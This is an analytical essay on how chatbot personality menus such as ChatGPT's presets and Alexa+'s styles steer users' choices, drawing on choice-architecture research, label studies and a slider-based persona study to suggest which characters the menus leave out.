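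Users pick only one personality from ChatGPT's menu, so a tendency to spread choices evenly can't explain which one they pick. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein tested this kind of single choice in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. In one experiment, 299 people chose a charity to receive a $10 donation in their name. Some saw three animal charities on separate lines and a fourth line offering a choice of three environmental charities. Others saw the environmental charities listed separately and the animal charities together. Everyone could choose any of the six charities and wrote down the name of their choice, so every option took the same effort. Animal charities got 85% of the choices when they had a line each and 53% when they shared one.

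Tannenbaum and colleagues found the same pattern with films, books, magazines, gambles, holidays and household chores. Across seven experiments, listing a category's options separately instead of grouping them raised the category's share by 28 percentage points on average. When indoor chores were listed separately, 82% of people chose one, compared with 44% when they were grouped. This helps to rule out the explanation that separate lines simply attract attention, because extra attention to something unpleasant should make people less willing to choose it.

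The researchers favor the explanation that people treat the layout as a clue to what others choose. Participants estimated that options would be more popular when they had their own lines. When people had to say how popular each category was before they saw the menu, the layout changed their choices by 29 points instead of 41. Most of the effect remained, so beliefs about popularity can't fully explain it. Those two findings come from the only experiments in the series that the researchers had not registered in advance, but a later registered experiment with 601 people again linked separate lines with higher estimates of popularity.

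ChatGPT gives each preset its own line, so this kind of steering would mainly arise if OpenAI reorganized the menu. Suppose it replaced Candid and Cynical with a single line reading "Blunt: choose Candid or Cynical" and left the other presets alone. Partition dependence predicts that fewer people in total would choose either one, even though both would still be available. OpenAI did something slightly similar in November 2025 when it put Cynical and Nerdy in brackets, which could have led readers to conclude that only a minority of people liked them.

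Partition dependence is less useful for judging whether listing Cynical leads more users to pick Candid, because Candid has its own line either way. Listing Cynical might help Candid a little if users who see two blunt characters infer that bluntness is popular and pick the milder one. But the experiments only regrouped the same items, so they don't show that adding an item has this effect.

The effect in chatbots is also probably smaller than 28 points. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe a related study in which grouping changed doctors' choices of hypothetical prescriptions by 11 points. Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with more relevant experience and among people with stronger preferences, but Li's replication did not confirm the finding on experience. If strong preferences do weaken the effect, someone who has tried all seven presets and loves Efficient should be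 hard to steer by regrouping the others.

### Adjusting a preset with More and Less

Anchoring has a narrower meaning in psychology than it does when people say that whatever they see first "anchors" their later choices. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which participants watched someone spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participants then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65, so an obviously irrelevant number had pulled their answers toward it. One explanation Tversky and Kahneman gave for such results was that people start from the number they have and don't adjust it far enough.

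Anchoring in this sense involves estimating a quantity, so if having Cynical on the list affected whether users picked Candid, that wouldn't be anchoring. ChatGPT's characteristic controls come closer, because a user deciding how much warmth to add to a preset is adjusting a quantity from a starting point that depends on the preset she chose.

For TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, Graham Barlow told ChatGPT that Christmas was a few days away and compared its replies under different combinations of settings. With Professional selected and warmth and enthusiasm turned down, the reply reminded him of a meeting with his line manager. With Cynical selected and both controls turned up, ChatGPT joked about shops in "full panic ballet mode" and then advised him to be gentler with himself. He liked this character, which he found by experimenting with the controls,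 and thought he might keep it.

The controls can change which preset is best for a user through coverage alone. If they had been available with the August 2025 list, and More raised a character's warmth by 2 points on the invented scale, the user with an ideal of (7, 8) could have taken Cynic, at (2, 8), and warmed it up to (4, 8). That is 3 points from her ideal, closer than Nerd, which is 4 away, so she should choose Cynic instead, even though her preferences haven't changed.

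Anchoring would be a separate effect. If she could set warmth anywhere from 0 to 10, she could reach the 7 she wants from either a cold or a warm character. If users who started cold stopped at 5 and equally warm-hearted users who started warm stopped at 8, the starting point would have influenced how much warmth they settled for. An experimenter could test this by assigning the starting character at random and giving everyone a slider. The present controls, More, Less and Default, are too coarse for this test, because two users who start from different presets may be unable to reach the same level of warmth even if they want to. Barlow said he would have preferred sliders because he wanted finer control.

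### Writing custom instructions after reading the list

A user who finds nothing she likes on the menu can describe a character of her own in custom instructions. But by then she has read OpenAI's descriptions of six preset ones, and research on creativity suggests these examples will influence what she writes.

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith published experiments in which engineers and engineering students designed simple objects, including a bicycle rack and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some of them saw an example first, and their designs shared more of its features, including its flaws, than the designs of people who saw no example. For instance, people who had seen a cup with a straw or mouthpiece were more likely to include one, even though the instructions ruled these out.

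Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher found a similar effect in 1993 when they asked people to invent creatures for another planet. Participants who first saw examples that all had four legs, antennae and a tail gave their own creatures these features more often than participants who saw no examples. The effect remained when people were asked to make something very different from the examples.

ChatGPT's menu is also a set of examples with features in common. Its one-line descriptions are almost entirely about manner (polished, chatty, direct, playful, concise or sarcastic). After reading them, a user might write "be direct and a bit sarcastic, but stay on my side", which is roughly the Candid preset with some Cynical mixed in. If she had started with a blank box, she might have thought about what she wants a chatbot to do, and written "ask what I've already tried before you suggest anything".

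Unlike the attraction or compromise effect, this would influence the characters users invent, not their choice among the characters OpenAI offers. It could also be useful, because many people have never thought about how they want a chatbot to talk, and a few examples give them words for it. Copying a faulty coffee cup makes a design worse, but a user may borrow "direct" from the menu because it describes exactly what she wanted.

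To measure how the menu influences custom instructions, OpenAI could ask some new users to write their instructions before seeing it and others to write them after. Raters who didn't know which group had written each set would count how many mentioned traits from the preset descriptions. If the second group mentioned those traits more often, the menu would have affected what users wrote. Asking both groups a month later how well their instructions suited them would help show whether the preset descriptions had helped or limited them.

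### Showing two menus at random

The experiments on attraction, compromise and grouping described here concern things like beer, cameras and charities, so predictions about chatbots based on them are inferences. OpenAI could test the most important prediction by randomly assigning half of a group of users to see the full menu and the other half to see a menu without Cynical.

If 10% of the users without Cynical choose Candid, then under regularity no more than 10% should choose it when Cynical is present, apart from chance differences between the groups. A share of 13% would therefore violate regularity. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance threshold, OpenAI would need about 1,770 people in each group. To detect an increase from 10% to 11%, it would need about 14,750 in each. Both numbers are tiny compared with the product's hundreds of millions of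 weekly users.

The count should include everyone who opens the menu, even those who keep Default. Cynical's presence might put some people off choosing a personality at all. If OpenAI counted only those who left Default, Candid's share could then rise because the total had shrunk, even if fewer people picked it. Leaving out the people who chose the decoy created the same problem in Sen's restaurant study.

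Both groups should also have the same default, model and hidden instructions, and no user should have opened the menu before. Someone who has used Cynical for months will notice that it is missing, and may react to losing it instead of choosing afresh.

A share of 13% would be good evidence that Cynical helps Candid, but 9% would be ambiguous. Cynical might only take a few of Candid's users, or it might take more of them while leading some people who would have picked other options to choose Candid. OpenAI could investigate this with a third group who see Cynical and its description in gray, marked as temporarily unavailable. This group would have the same choices as the group who never see Cynical, so if more of them pick Candid, coverage can't be the reason. The label might itself affect people, since some will want what they can't have and others may be annoyed, so the gray version would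 work best alongside the simpler comparison.

As with the pop-up, OpenAI should count users again after a month. If Candid's extra users have gone back to Friendly, the menu affected only their initial choice. If they still use Candid, the menu may have helped them find a character they like, or they may have become used to it.

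## Names that tie several traits together

Most presets combine several traits, with one in the name and the others in the description. The name of ChatGPT's Candid preset suggests that it is direct. OpenAI also describes it as encouraging and tells users to expect clear next steps and less small talk. Scoring Candid only on warmth and bluntness would leave out much of what users get.

Cynical combines bluntness with sarcasm and a tone that "signals patience limits clearly". OpenAI recommends Friendly for decisions and planning, and says its replies bring up trade-offs and likely outcomes, though the name suggests only warmth. Someone who picks it to complain about a bad day may get help weighing their options. Under Efficient, ChatGPT keeps its answers short and, where it can, breaks a problem down into "inputs, levers, and outputs".

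OpenAI's sample replies show the extra traits. When a user asks for quick advice before a big presentation, ChatGPT's Candid reply advises them to think about helping the audience instead of impressing it, and ends with "You've got this." The Cynical reply says nobody cares about the slides as much as the user thinks, and later tells them to check their zipper.

Suppose a user has drafted a grant application and wants severe criticism without encouragement or jokes. The Candid preset includes encouragement, and Cynical includes jokes. Efficient and Professional include neither, but OpenAI recommends them for troubleshooting and workplace documents, and it promises "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs" only for Candid. She could choose Candid and turn down warmth and enthusiasm, though OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the encouragement that removes. She could also choose Efficient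 and add a custom instruction to list the faults, worst first, without praise. She knows what she wants, but renaming or reordering the presets wouldn't help because none of them offers that combination.

Custom instructions can also interfere with a preset that already suits the user. In *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (Daring Fireball, 2025), John Gruber writes that before the presets existed, he had told ChatGPT to use a neutral tone and not to pretend to be his friend, which helped a little. After he switched to the Robot preset, the same instructions made the replies worse, because ChatGPT would occasionally announce that it was giving him the facts without sentimentality, just as he liked them. He deleted the instructions and used Robot alone.

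A bundle can also contain traits that its designer didn't intend. According to OpenAI, Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as under the other options combined. OpenAI traced this to the preset's training, which had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. Users couldn't have learned of this trait from the preset's name or description.

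### Five dimensions and four styles on Alexa+

Amazon has published more than OpenAI about how it puts its bundles together. In February 2026 it added three styles, Brief, Chill and Sweet, to Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant, as Android Authority's *You can now set Alexa Plus to get right to the point* (2026) reported. Sassy followed a month later, according to Digital Trends, and Begeek's *Amazon donne enfin un nouveau ton à Alexa* (2026) listed the same four styles in September. Users can also keep the original Alexa, which makes five choices.

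Amazon says it builds every style from five dimensions, and it names both ends of each dimension. It states where the Brief and Sweet styles fall on some of them. The entries in italics below are inferences from Amazon's descriptions, rounded to the nearer end.

| Style | Expressiveness (concise or verbose) | Emotional openness (reserved or enthusiastic) | Formality (professional or casual) | Directness (diplomatic or blunt) | Humor (subtle or overtly sarcastic) |
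|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | concise | *reserved* | casual | blunt | subtle |
| Chill | *verbose* | *reserved* | *casual* | *diplomatic* | *subtle* |
| Sweet | *verbose* | enthusiastic | casual | *diplomatic* | *subtle* |
| Sassy | *verbose* | *enthusiastic* | *casual* | *blunt* | *overt* |

The names describe far fewer traits than the table lists. "Brief" refers only to length, but a user who chooses it for short answers also gets a casual manner and very little humor. "Sassy" suggests wit, but Amazon adds occasional censored profanity, and adults can't get the wit without the swearing. Because of the profanity, the style requires extra security checks in the Alexa app and is unavailable when Amazon Kids is on. Android Authority's reporter thought the sample of "Sweet" sounded almost "a little flirtatious".

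If each of the five dimensions had three levels (low, middle and high), there would be 243 possible characters, and the five on the menu would cover about 2% of them. With only two levels, there would be 32 possible characters, and the menu would cover about 16%.

The gap between 2% and 16% is a reason to distrust the method. Amazon hasn't said how many levels it uses. Ten levels per dimension would give 100,000 combinations, and five characters would be 0.005% of them. The menu would be no worse for users, though, because few people could tell the additional characters apart. Someone who asks Alexa to set a timer will hardly notice whether its directness is at level six or level seven.

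Some combinations also make little sense. Eight of the 32 two-level combinations require a character to be both diplomatic and overtly sarcastic, which is hard to do. Without those eight, the five characters would be about 21% of the total.

Other combinations make sense but are rare in practice. *APM* (2026) groups the stylistic attributes of language models' replies by how they vary together. One scale ran from enthusiastic and colloquial to dry, neutral and formal. Amazon treats emotional openness and formality as separate dimensions, but a chatbot's replies may rarely be both enthusiastic and formal. The analysis describes what models tend to write, and people may still want that combination, which is familiar from good retirement speeches.

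Separate controls for each dimension might not solve the problem either. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) used synthetic dialogues to test how prompting a chatbot for one trait affects others, covering 12 style features common in research. Asking for a concise agent also made it seem less expert. Another language model judged the dialogues, so people might see smaller or different side effects. Still, if a user set five sliders, each could also change other traits, leaving the user with a bundle created by the model instead of by Amazon.

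### Measuring distance instead of counting

For most users, the distance to the closest character matters more than an exact match. In the two-level version, two characters count as neighbors here if they differ on only one dimension. On the placements in the table, the four styles match four of the 32 combinations, and another 14 are neighbors of at least one style. Someone who wants a more talkative Brief, for example, has to give up only one trait. So 18 of the 32 combinations, or 56%, match a style or neighbor one, even without the original Alexa.

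The remaining 14 combinations differ from every style by at least two traits. Six of them pair diplomacy with overt sarcasm, which few people will want. The other eight are all professional. One is concise, reserved, diplomatic and only faintly humorous, which is roughly how a good hotel receptionist talks. Another is a severe critic who goes into detail and offers no cheerleading.

The shortage of professional characters requires only that all four styles be casual, so most of the guesses in the table don't affect it. Amazon calls Brief and Sweet casual, and a "laid-back friend" and an assistant that swears can safely be read as casual too. Changing one trait of a casual style makes it professional only if that trait is formality. The four styles are therefore within one trait of at most four of the 16 professional combinations, whatever their other traits are.

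The original Alexa might fill part of the gap, but Amazon doesn't place it on the five dimensions. If it counts as professional, the five characters together come within one trait of at most nine of the 16. If it counts as casual, like the other four, that number drops to at most five.

The humor dimension runs from subtle wit to overt sarcasm, so neither end is an assistant that never jokes. Brief comes close, since Amazon says it uses "minimal humor", but long answers with no humor fall outside the published scale.

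These figures assume that every dimension is equally important and every combination equally popular, which is unlikely. Formality may matter little to people who mostly ask a kitchen speaker about the weather. If hardly anyone wants a professional Alexa, the menu serves its users better than 18 out of 32 suggests. To find out, Amazon would need to ask users what they want on each dimension before showing them the styles.

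Amazon does keep one important trait, voice, out of the bundle. Users choose Alexa's voice separately, so the five styles and eight voices give 40 combinations. They also set the style for each device, so a household can have Brief in the kitchen and Sweet in a bedroom.

### When Robot became Efficient

OpenAI's renaming of presets in November 2025 can't show whether a name alone steers users, because the company made other changes on the same day. It said in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that Friendly (formerly Listener) and Efficient (formerly Robot) would remain "with updates", but didn't specify the updates. It also introduced a new model, made the default warmer and added three presets. If Efficient attracted more users than Robot had, the cause could have been the name, the updated behavior or a default that some people now found too warm.

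Cynic and Nerd are slightly better cases. OpenAI said it was keeping them "unchanged" as Cynical and Nerdy, so in principle only their names were different. But turning a noun into an adjective is a much smaller change than renaming Robot to Efficient. The presets also ran on a new model and appeared beside new alternatives, and OpenAI has published no figures on how many people chose them before and after the change.

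Gruber's reaction shows how the new name could mislead someone. He liked Robot so much that it had changed how he felt about ChatGPT, and he worried when he found it gone from the settings. He considers Efficient a worse name, asking, "Shouldn't they all be efficient?" He mainly likes the preset for its lack of emotion, so he thinks "Unemotional" would be the most accurate name. He thinks "Robot" was a strong clue for people who dislike phoniness, but Efficient "doesn't offer nearly enough of a clue" to how different the preset is.

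Gruber's complaint is about which of the preset's traits it is named after. Robot and Efficient both refer to a preset that gives short, plain answers. The old name, Robot, would attract people who are tired of sympathy from a computer and put off people who find that idea bleak. Efficient should attract anyone in a hurry, including some who will be surprised by how cold the answers are. Gruber is only one user, and an enthusiastic one, so he can't tell us how many people fall into each group.

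Listener and Friendly also emphasize different traits. A listener lets other people talk, which suits a preset that reflects the user's thoughts back and sometimes asks a question. Friendly is broader, and like Efficient, it names a quality hardly anyone would refuse. Cynical is the only name left on ChatGPT's list that is usually a criticism, so users who judge by the name may avoid it.

Users who avoid Cynical because of its name may miss a character they would like. When Gruber selected it and asked ChatGPT for relaxation tips, ChatGPT began by saying it was "not thrilled" he was stressed and was "begrudgingly trying to help". He disliked the reply and thought it neither cynical nor sarcastic, but someone else might see affection beneath the grumbling.

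### The same chatbot under a different label

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) compared labels on an otherwise identical chatbot, which OpenAI's renaming did not allow. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, they told people that they were about to plan a trip with a bot "modeled after" one of four characters: a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. A fifth group got no label.

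The researchers had picked these labels because other people associated them with different levels of warmth and competence. The executive, for instance, seemed competent but cold, and the toddler seemed warm but not competent. Five hired customer-support workers, not a bot, answered every message. They used an emotionally neutral tone and the same database of flights and hotels, and did not know which label the user had seen. After excluding 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, the researchers analyzed answers from 140 participants.

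The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The first row comes from a separate group of 80 people, each of whom read about one character and never used the bot.

| | Competent label | Less competent label |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try the bot | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| Expected usability, before the chat | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability, after the chat | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |

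Labels that suggested competence made people more willing to try the bot but less satisfied after using it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by the contrast between what people expected and what they experienced. A person expecting a toddler is pleased to get a working itinerary, while a person expecting a professional notices that the bot can't answer a question about luggage.

Warmth worked differently. People whose bot had a warm label expected it to be warmer (3.53 against 2.71), but afterward the two groups rated its warmth nearly the same. Those given the warm label still wrote more, averaging 101 words against 82, and said they would be more willing to cooperate with the bot.

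Of these results, the one for willingness to try is the closest to steering, because it shows that a label can affect which chatbot people want before they know how it behaves. If this carries over to presets, names such as Efficient and Professional should attract users and also make them less forgiving of mistakes. The differences would almost certainly be smaller, because a toddler is an obviously poor choice of travel agent, and Robot and Efficient probably differ much less than a toddler and a professional do. In a second experiment with intermediate labels, such as "middle schooler" and "recent graduate", only the toddler differed significantly from any of the others in how willing people were to keep using the bot. With about 20 people per label, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

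A later experiment used a real language model and described its motives instead of giving it a character. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, introduced the same mental-health chatbot as caring, as manipulative or as having no motives. According to MIT News, most people who were told it was caring believed it, while fewer than half of those told it was manipulative thought it was malicious. People who believed it was caring also rated its performance higher than people who thought it was manipulative. The researchers assigned the introductions at random but not the beliefs, so the higher ratings may reflect that people who found the chatbot helpful were more willing to believe it cared.

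A role can also lead people to look for traits that its description doesn't mention. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked 148 students which qualities mattered most in a "Friend/Companion Bot" offering warm, non-judgmental support and in a "Coach/Counselor Bot" offering structured guidance. The students associated the friend with the warmth in its description, but also with humor and playfulness, which the description hadn't mentioned. A preset's name could similarly lead users to associate several traits with it before the company adds any. The students never talked to either bot, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed if the friend lacked humor.

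Many other studies of chatbot roles do little to isolate the effect of the name. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* describes a field in which friend-like chatbots use informal language and empathic cues, while servant-like ones use formal language. If people trust one more than the other, the cause could be the role or the way it talks. The same problem arises when a company renames a preset and updates its behavior on the same day.

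Some labels barely change how people perceive a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of the people who saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI remembered it afterward, but any effect on how warmly they felt toward the chatbot was smaller than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), with 2,610 participants, also found that a basic AI label had no significant effect on perceptions. A more explicit warning about a sycophantic chatbot's flattery and the possible impact of that flattery slightly lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's answers (a Cohen's d of 0.14), but didn't change how understood and cared for they felt.

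Participants presumably already knew they were talking to AI, so the basic label gave them little new information. A preset's name is more informative, at least for someone who has never tried the preset. Its influence should shrink once users have better information. Amazon lets people hear each Alexa+ style answer "How's it going?" before they choose. OpenAI's help page has written samples, but a user who goes straight to the ChatGPT dropdown has only the name and a few words of description.

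## What preset lists leave out

Users can compare the options on ChatGPT's menu, but they have to think of the missing ones themselves. People seem to be bad at this, even after being told that a list is incomplete.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this problem with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes of a failure into branches, in this case the reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh labeled "All Other Problems". Some college students saw the full tree, and two more groups saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. Every student estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

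Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those failures into "other". The table shows how many they did move, and how professional mechanics did when the experiment was repeated. The figures come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Who saw the pruned tree, and what it lacked | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" if people had allowed for the gap |
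|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; no battery, fuel or engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the top row moved about 16% of the missing failures into "other" and blamed the battery, fuel system and engine for the rest. They had been told that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, moved about 41%, though that figure is rough because there were only 29 of them. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems harsh. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

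Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for why people give too little weight to causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Failing to think of the causes mattered most, and uncertainty about the branches also contributed.

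Omissions may be easier to notice in a chatbot menu than in a fault tree. The students had to estimate percentages, whereas a chatbot user only has to notice that all seven presets irritate her. The finding is more likely to apply to someone who quite likes Friendly and has never imagined, say, a chatbot that asks questions before it answers, because she has no complaint and nothing on the menu prompts her to think of one.

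ChatGPT's dropdown has no "other" option. The nearest equivalent is the custom instructions box, where a user can describe a character that isn't listed. If she doesn't ask for one because the list looks complete, the menu has steered her away from a character she could have had. If no setting could produce that character, the problem is coverage rather than steering.

### Characters people built with sliders

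People who try to list the missing characters by studying the menu, including its designers, may overlook some of them. A better method is to let people build a character without a list, then measure how far each result is from the nearest preset.

The closest published study is *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality while they talked to it. The participants, recruited online, were 19 to 58 years old, and 80% used chatbots at least weekly. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and its page looked like ChatGPT with eight sliders at the side. Each slider had five positions, and the system prompt had behavior instructions for each position.

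| Slider | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Decency | Blunt, rude, sarcastic | Gracious and gentle |
| Profoundness | Casual and shallow | Philosophical and poetic |
| Instability | Calm and steady | Erratic and emotional |
| Vibrancy | Flat and minimal | Dramatic and expressive |
| Engagement | Detached and short | Chatty, with many questions |
| Neuroticism | Confident and decisive | Anxious, wanting reassurance |
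| Serviceability | Passive | Thorough and proactive |
| Subservience | Independent, may challenge the user | Obedient, always agrees |

Each participant did three tasks in random order. In the "informational" task, they talked through a stressful week with a big deadline. In the "emotional" task, they discussed a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich that chased them through their old high school. In the "appraisal" task, which called for help in judging a situation, they were in charge of a team with one idle member and one stubborn one. Participants set all eight sliders before each conversation. Each conversation lasted six exchanges, and they could move one slider after each of the chatbot's replies.

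Jayasiriwardene and colleagues grouped similar settings with latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters of people with similar scores. They did this separately for each task, at the start and at the end.

| Task | Profiles (start → end) | Largest at the start | Largest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 4 → 3 | Balanced Engaging Guide, 51.7% | High-Functioning Supportive Partner, 46.7% |
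| Emotional | 2 → 2 | Supportive Engager, 81% | Highly Capable Supportive Partner, 58.3% |
| Appraisal | 6 → 5 | Stable Service-Oriented Assistant, 43.3% | Stable Reliable Helper, 58.3% |

A second profile, which the researchers call the Calm Reliable Assistant, was nearly as common at the end of the informational task, when 38.3% of participants chose it. It had high Serviceability and low settings on most other sliders. At the start of the appraisal task, 15% of participants chose a Reserved Minimalist, with low settings on every slider.

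The profile names call for some caution because ChatGPT wrote them from each group's average settings, although the researchers then checked them. The researchers argue that people moved from distant roles, such as a guide, toward closer ones, such as a partner. But in the emotional task, the descriptions of the "Engager" and the "Partner" list the same four high traits: Decency, Engagement, Profoundness and Serviceability. Some of the movement toward partnership may therefore be a difference in names.

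Across the three tasks, people changed the Engagement and Decency sliders least, and the Neuroticism, Subservience and Instability sliders most. After each task, they ticked the traits they had found noticeable or relevant. Of the 60 people, between 39 and 43 ticked Engagement, depending on the task, and no more than eight ticked Neuroticism or Instability. People apparently knew how polite and talkative they wanted the chatbot to be, and made most of their corrections to other traits.

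How participants reached their final settings is less clear. In the emotional task, 63.3% raised and lowered sliders in response to what the chatbot had just written. In the informational task, 63.3% kept experimenting according to the results section, but most people chose early and made only small changes according to the discussion. That part of the study therefore doesn't establish how firm their preferences were.

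Before the first task, participants saw three example characters called Warm Supporter, Blunt Expert and Reflective Guide, which may have influenced what they built. The researchers told the chatbot to ask questions and save its complete answer for the last of the six exchanges, regardless of the slider settings. One participant complained about how long the answer took. A quarter of the participants noticed little effect from moving the sliders, and some may have moved them out of curiosity. The "informational" task was about stress, so the study doesn't show which character people want when they ask for a tax rule or a bug fix.

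Participants' trust in AI in general averaged 3.57 out of 5 beforehand, and their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 afterward. The study had no second group using a fixed personality, so the difference doesn't show that the sliders made people more trusting, and participants may just have liked this chatbot.

Studying characters that people write in their own words would test a menu more directly. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues mention two systems that come closer. CloChat let people specify a persona's knowledge, interests, way of speaking and appearance, and ChatLab combined free text with a choice of avatars and voices for emotional support. Neither seems to have led to a comparison with a commercial preset list. OpenAI could make that comparison using the custom instructions its users have already written, but it would have to account for many of those users having read the menu first.

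### The common profiles and ChatGPT's list

Judging by the published descriptions, ChatGPT's menu is fairly close to the profiles most participants ended with. Friendly resembles the two "partners", since it is warm and chatty and helps users think through decisions. Efficient is much like the Calm Reliable Assistant. The Stable Reliable Helper, which is polite, helpful and moderate on most other traits, could match either Default or Professional without the jargon.

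Cynical and Quirky have no counterpart among the largest profiles, but they may still be useful on the menu. If most people are content with something like Friendly, a second warm and helpful preset would add little, while a sarcastic one could give a minority an option much closer to what they want. Two participants in the slider study wanted a "more rough and honest" chatbot because that was how their friends talked.

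Seven participants asked for presets that they could then fine-tune, even though they already had eight sliders. Their suggestions included a "wise old man" and a "business coach". These are roles that imply an age or a profession, whereas ChatGPT's presets are adjectives that describe a manner. The Professional preset makes ChatGPT write like someone in an office, but a business coach would also set goals and ask the next week whether the user had met them.

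### Six missing characters, checked

The slider study and the menu's descriptions suggest six characters that ChatGPT might be missing, though it already has some of them, at least in part.

One omission is a courteous opponent, a character that keeps disagreeing without sarcasm. OpenAI's Candid preset does some of this. OpenAI promises honest feedback and plain warnings about risks, and when asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Candid begins with "not really". Its description doesn't include sustained opposition, though, such as arguing against a plan the user is fond of or keeping to an objection after the user has answered it. On the sliders, a participant could have built a polite opponent by setting Decency high and Subservience low, but the researchers don't report how many did.

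The clearest gap is a character that asks before it answers. OpenAI promises only an occasional clarifying question, under Friendly. The help page shows sample replies to nine requests under all seven options, and none of the 63 begins by asking the user for information. Friendly comes closest when someone wants ideas for a rainy day. It starts with "Depends what you want the day to feel like", but then gives answers for two possible moods without letting the user choose. The participant who found the slow chatbot annoying is a reason to keep this character out of the default, but offering it as an option would affect only the users who chose it.

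The presets include a character that avoids sounding like a person, but not one that also gives long answers. Efficient is impersonal but brief, as in its reply about an unanswered message, "Without more data you cannot conclude anything". Someone who wants a long answer with no personal touch, like an encyclopedia article, might try Professional, but its reply about the rainy day starts with a conversational line, "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here".

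A character that foregrounds doubt would open with how sure it is, what it doesn't know and what would change its answer. Candid mentions gaps, and Efficient occasionally cites sources, but no preset description includes stating confidence. The slider study doesn't show whether people want this. Its only slider for hedging was Neuroticism, which also increased apologies and anxiety, and people can dislike an anxious chatbot but value a calm one that admits uncertainty. One argument for leaving this character off the menu is that users of every preset should learn when an answer is doubtful, and a separate "doubtful" option might suggest that the other presets needn't mention it. Menus would still lack an option for users who want to read the doubts before the answer.

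Manners from other cultures are missing too, apart from the workplace verb forms that Professional uses in some languages. A French speaker may want ChatGPT to address her formally but warmly, and no preset is described as offering both. In Candid and Cynical, honesty means bluntness, but many people learn to disagree by hinting and would find a hint both clear and kind. The sample replies are all in English, so they don't show whether Friendly adapts by itself in Korean or Arabic.

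The last thing preset lists may leave out is a character that changes with the situation, and the slider study is most useful on this point. In the informational task, 38.3% of participants ended with an assistant that was low on almost everything except helpfulness. In the emotional task, 58.3% ended with one that was also high on politeness, engagement and depth. These group percentages don't show how many individuals chose differently between tasks, but they suggest that one setting doesn't suit every task.

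ChatGPT already varies its personality a little. It drops the personality when it writes an email or code, and Cynical, according to its description, gives direct, practical answers "when it matters". But the selected preset stays the same whether the user is arguing about films or talking about a bereavement. ChatGPT arguably handled this better before November 2025, because a user could keep one chat with Cynic for brainstorming and another with Listener for personal matters. Now she would have to return to the settings each time she wanted to switch. Letting users attach a preset to a single chat would solve much of this problem without adding a new character.

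### Different manners and different views

All six candidates concern how a chatbot behaves toward the user. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that current products offer a narrow range of personas, typically a single friendly and helpful assistant, although many more are possible. The paper uses "persona" to mean a chatbot's values and preferences as well as its tone.

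They connect this single voice to three harms: users think less for themselves, their beliefs shift toward the chatbot's political leanings or become more entrenched, and answers converge on an average that leaves out cultural and moral differences. They propose showing several personas at once, each with its own perspective or area of expertise. The idea comes partly from online games such as *World of Warcraft*, where players choose roles, such as healer and priest, that do different jobs and depend on one another.

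On this view, ChatGPT's menu would still be narrow even if it offered 50 styles. OpenAI's samples support this. None of the seven replies about the unanswered message suggests, for instance, that the user might have noticed something real if this friend normally replies within a minute.

The paper is a narrative review, in which researchers select and interpret existing work. Two coauthors searched the literature with Google Scholar and an AI search tool, and they describe their selection as illustrative. The review includes no experiment, so it can't show that people who see several personas think more carefully or hold more varied views. Ghosh and colleagues call for research on this question. Their statement that popular chatbots hide the selection of personas from users is fair for the system prompt but not for ChatGPT's dropdown, which anyone can open.

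The fault-tree results are a reason for caution about showing users three perspectives side by side as a remedy. Users may assume that those three are the main ones, just as the students behaved as though three branches covered most of what can go wrong with a car, whereas a single answer at least looks like one opinion. An experiment could test this by showing readers either one persona or three, then asking how many other reasonable positions exist.

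The review also cites research in which chatbots drifted noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight exchanges. The conversations in the slider study ended after six, and most of OpenAI's samples are a few sentences long. A preset could therefore match what a user wants at the start of a long conversation but match it less closely by the end.

### Left out on purpose or overlooked

Companies rarely explain why they leave a character off the menu, so the reason usually has to be inferred. One useful test is to request the character in custom instructions. If the chatbot will play it, safety is unlikely to be why the company left it out, although the company may still not want to offer the character under its own name.

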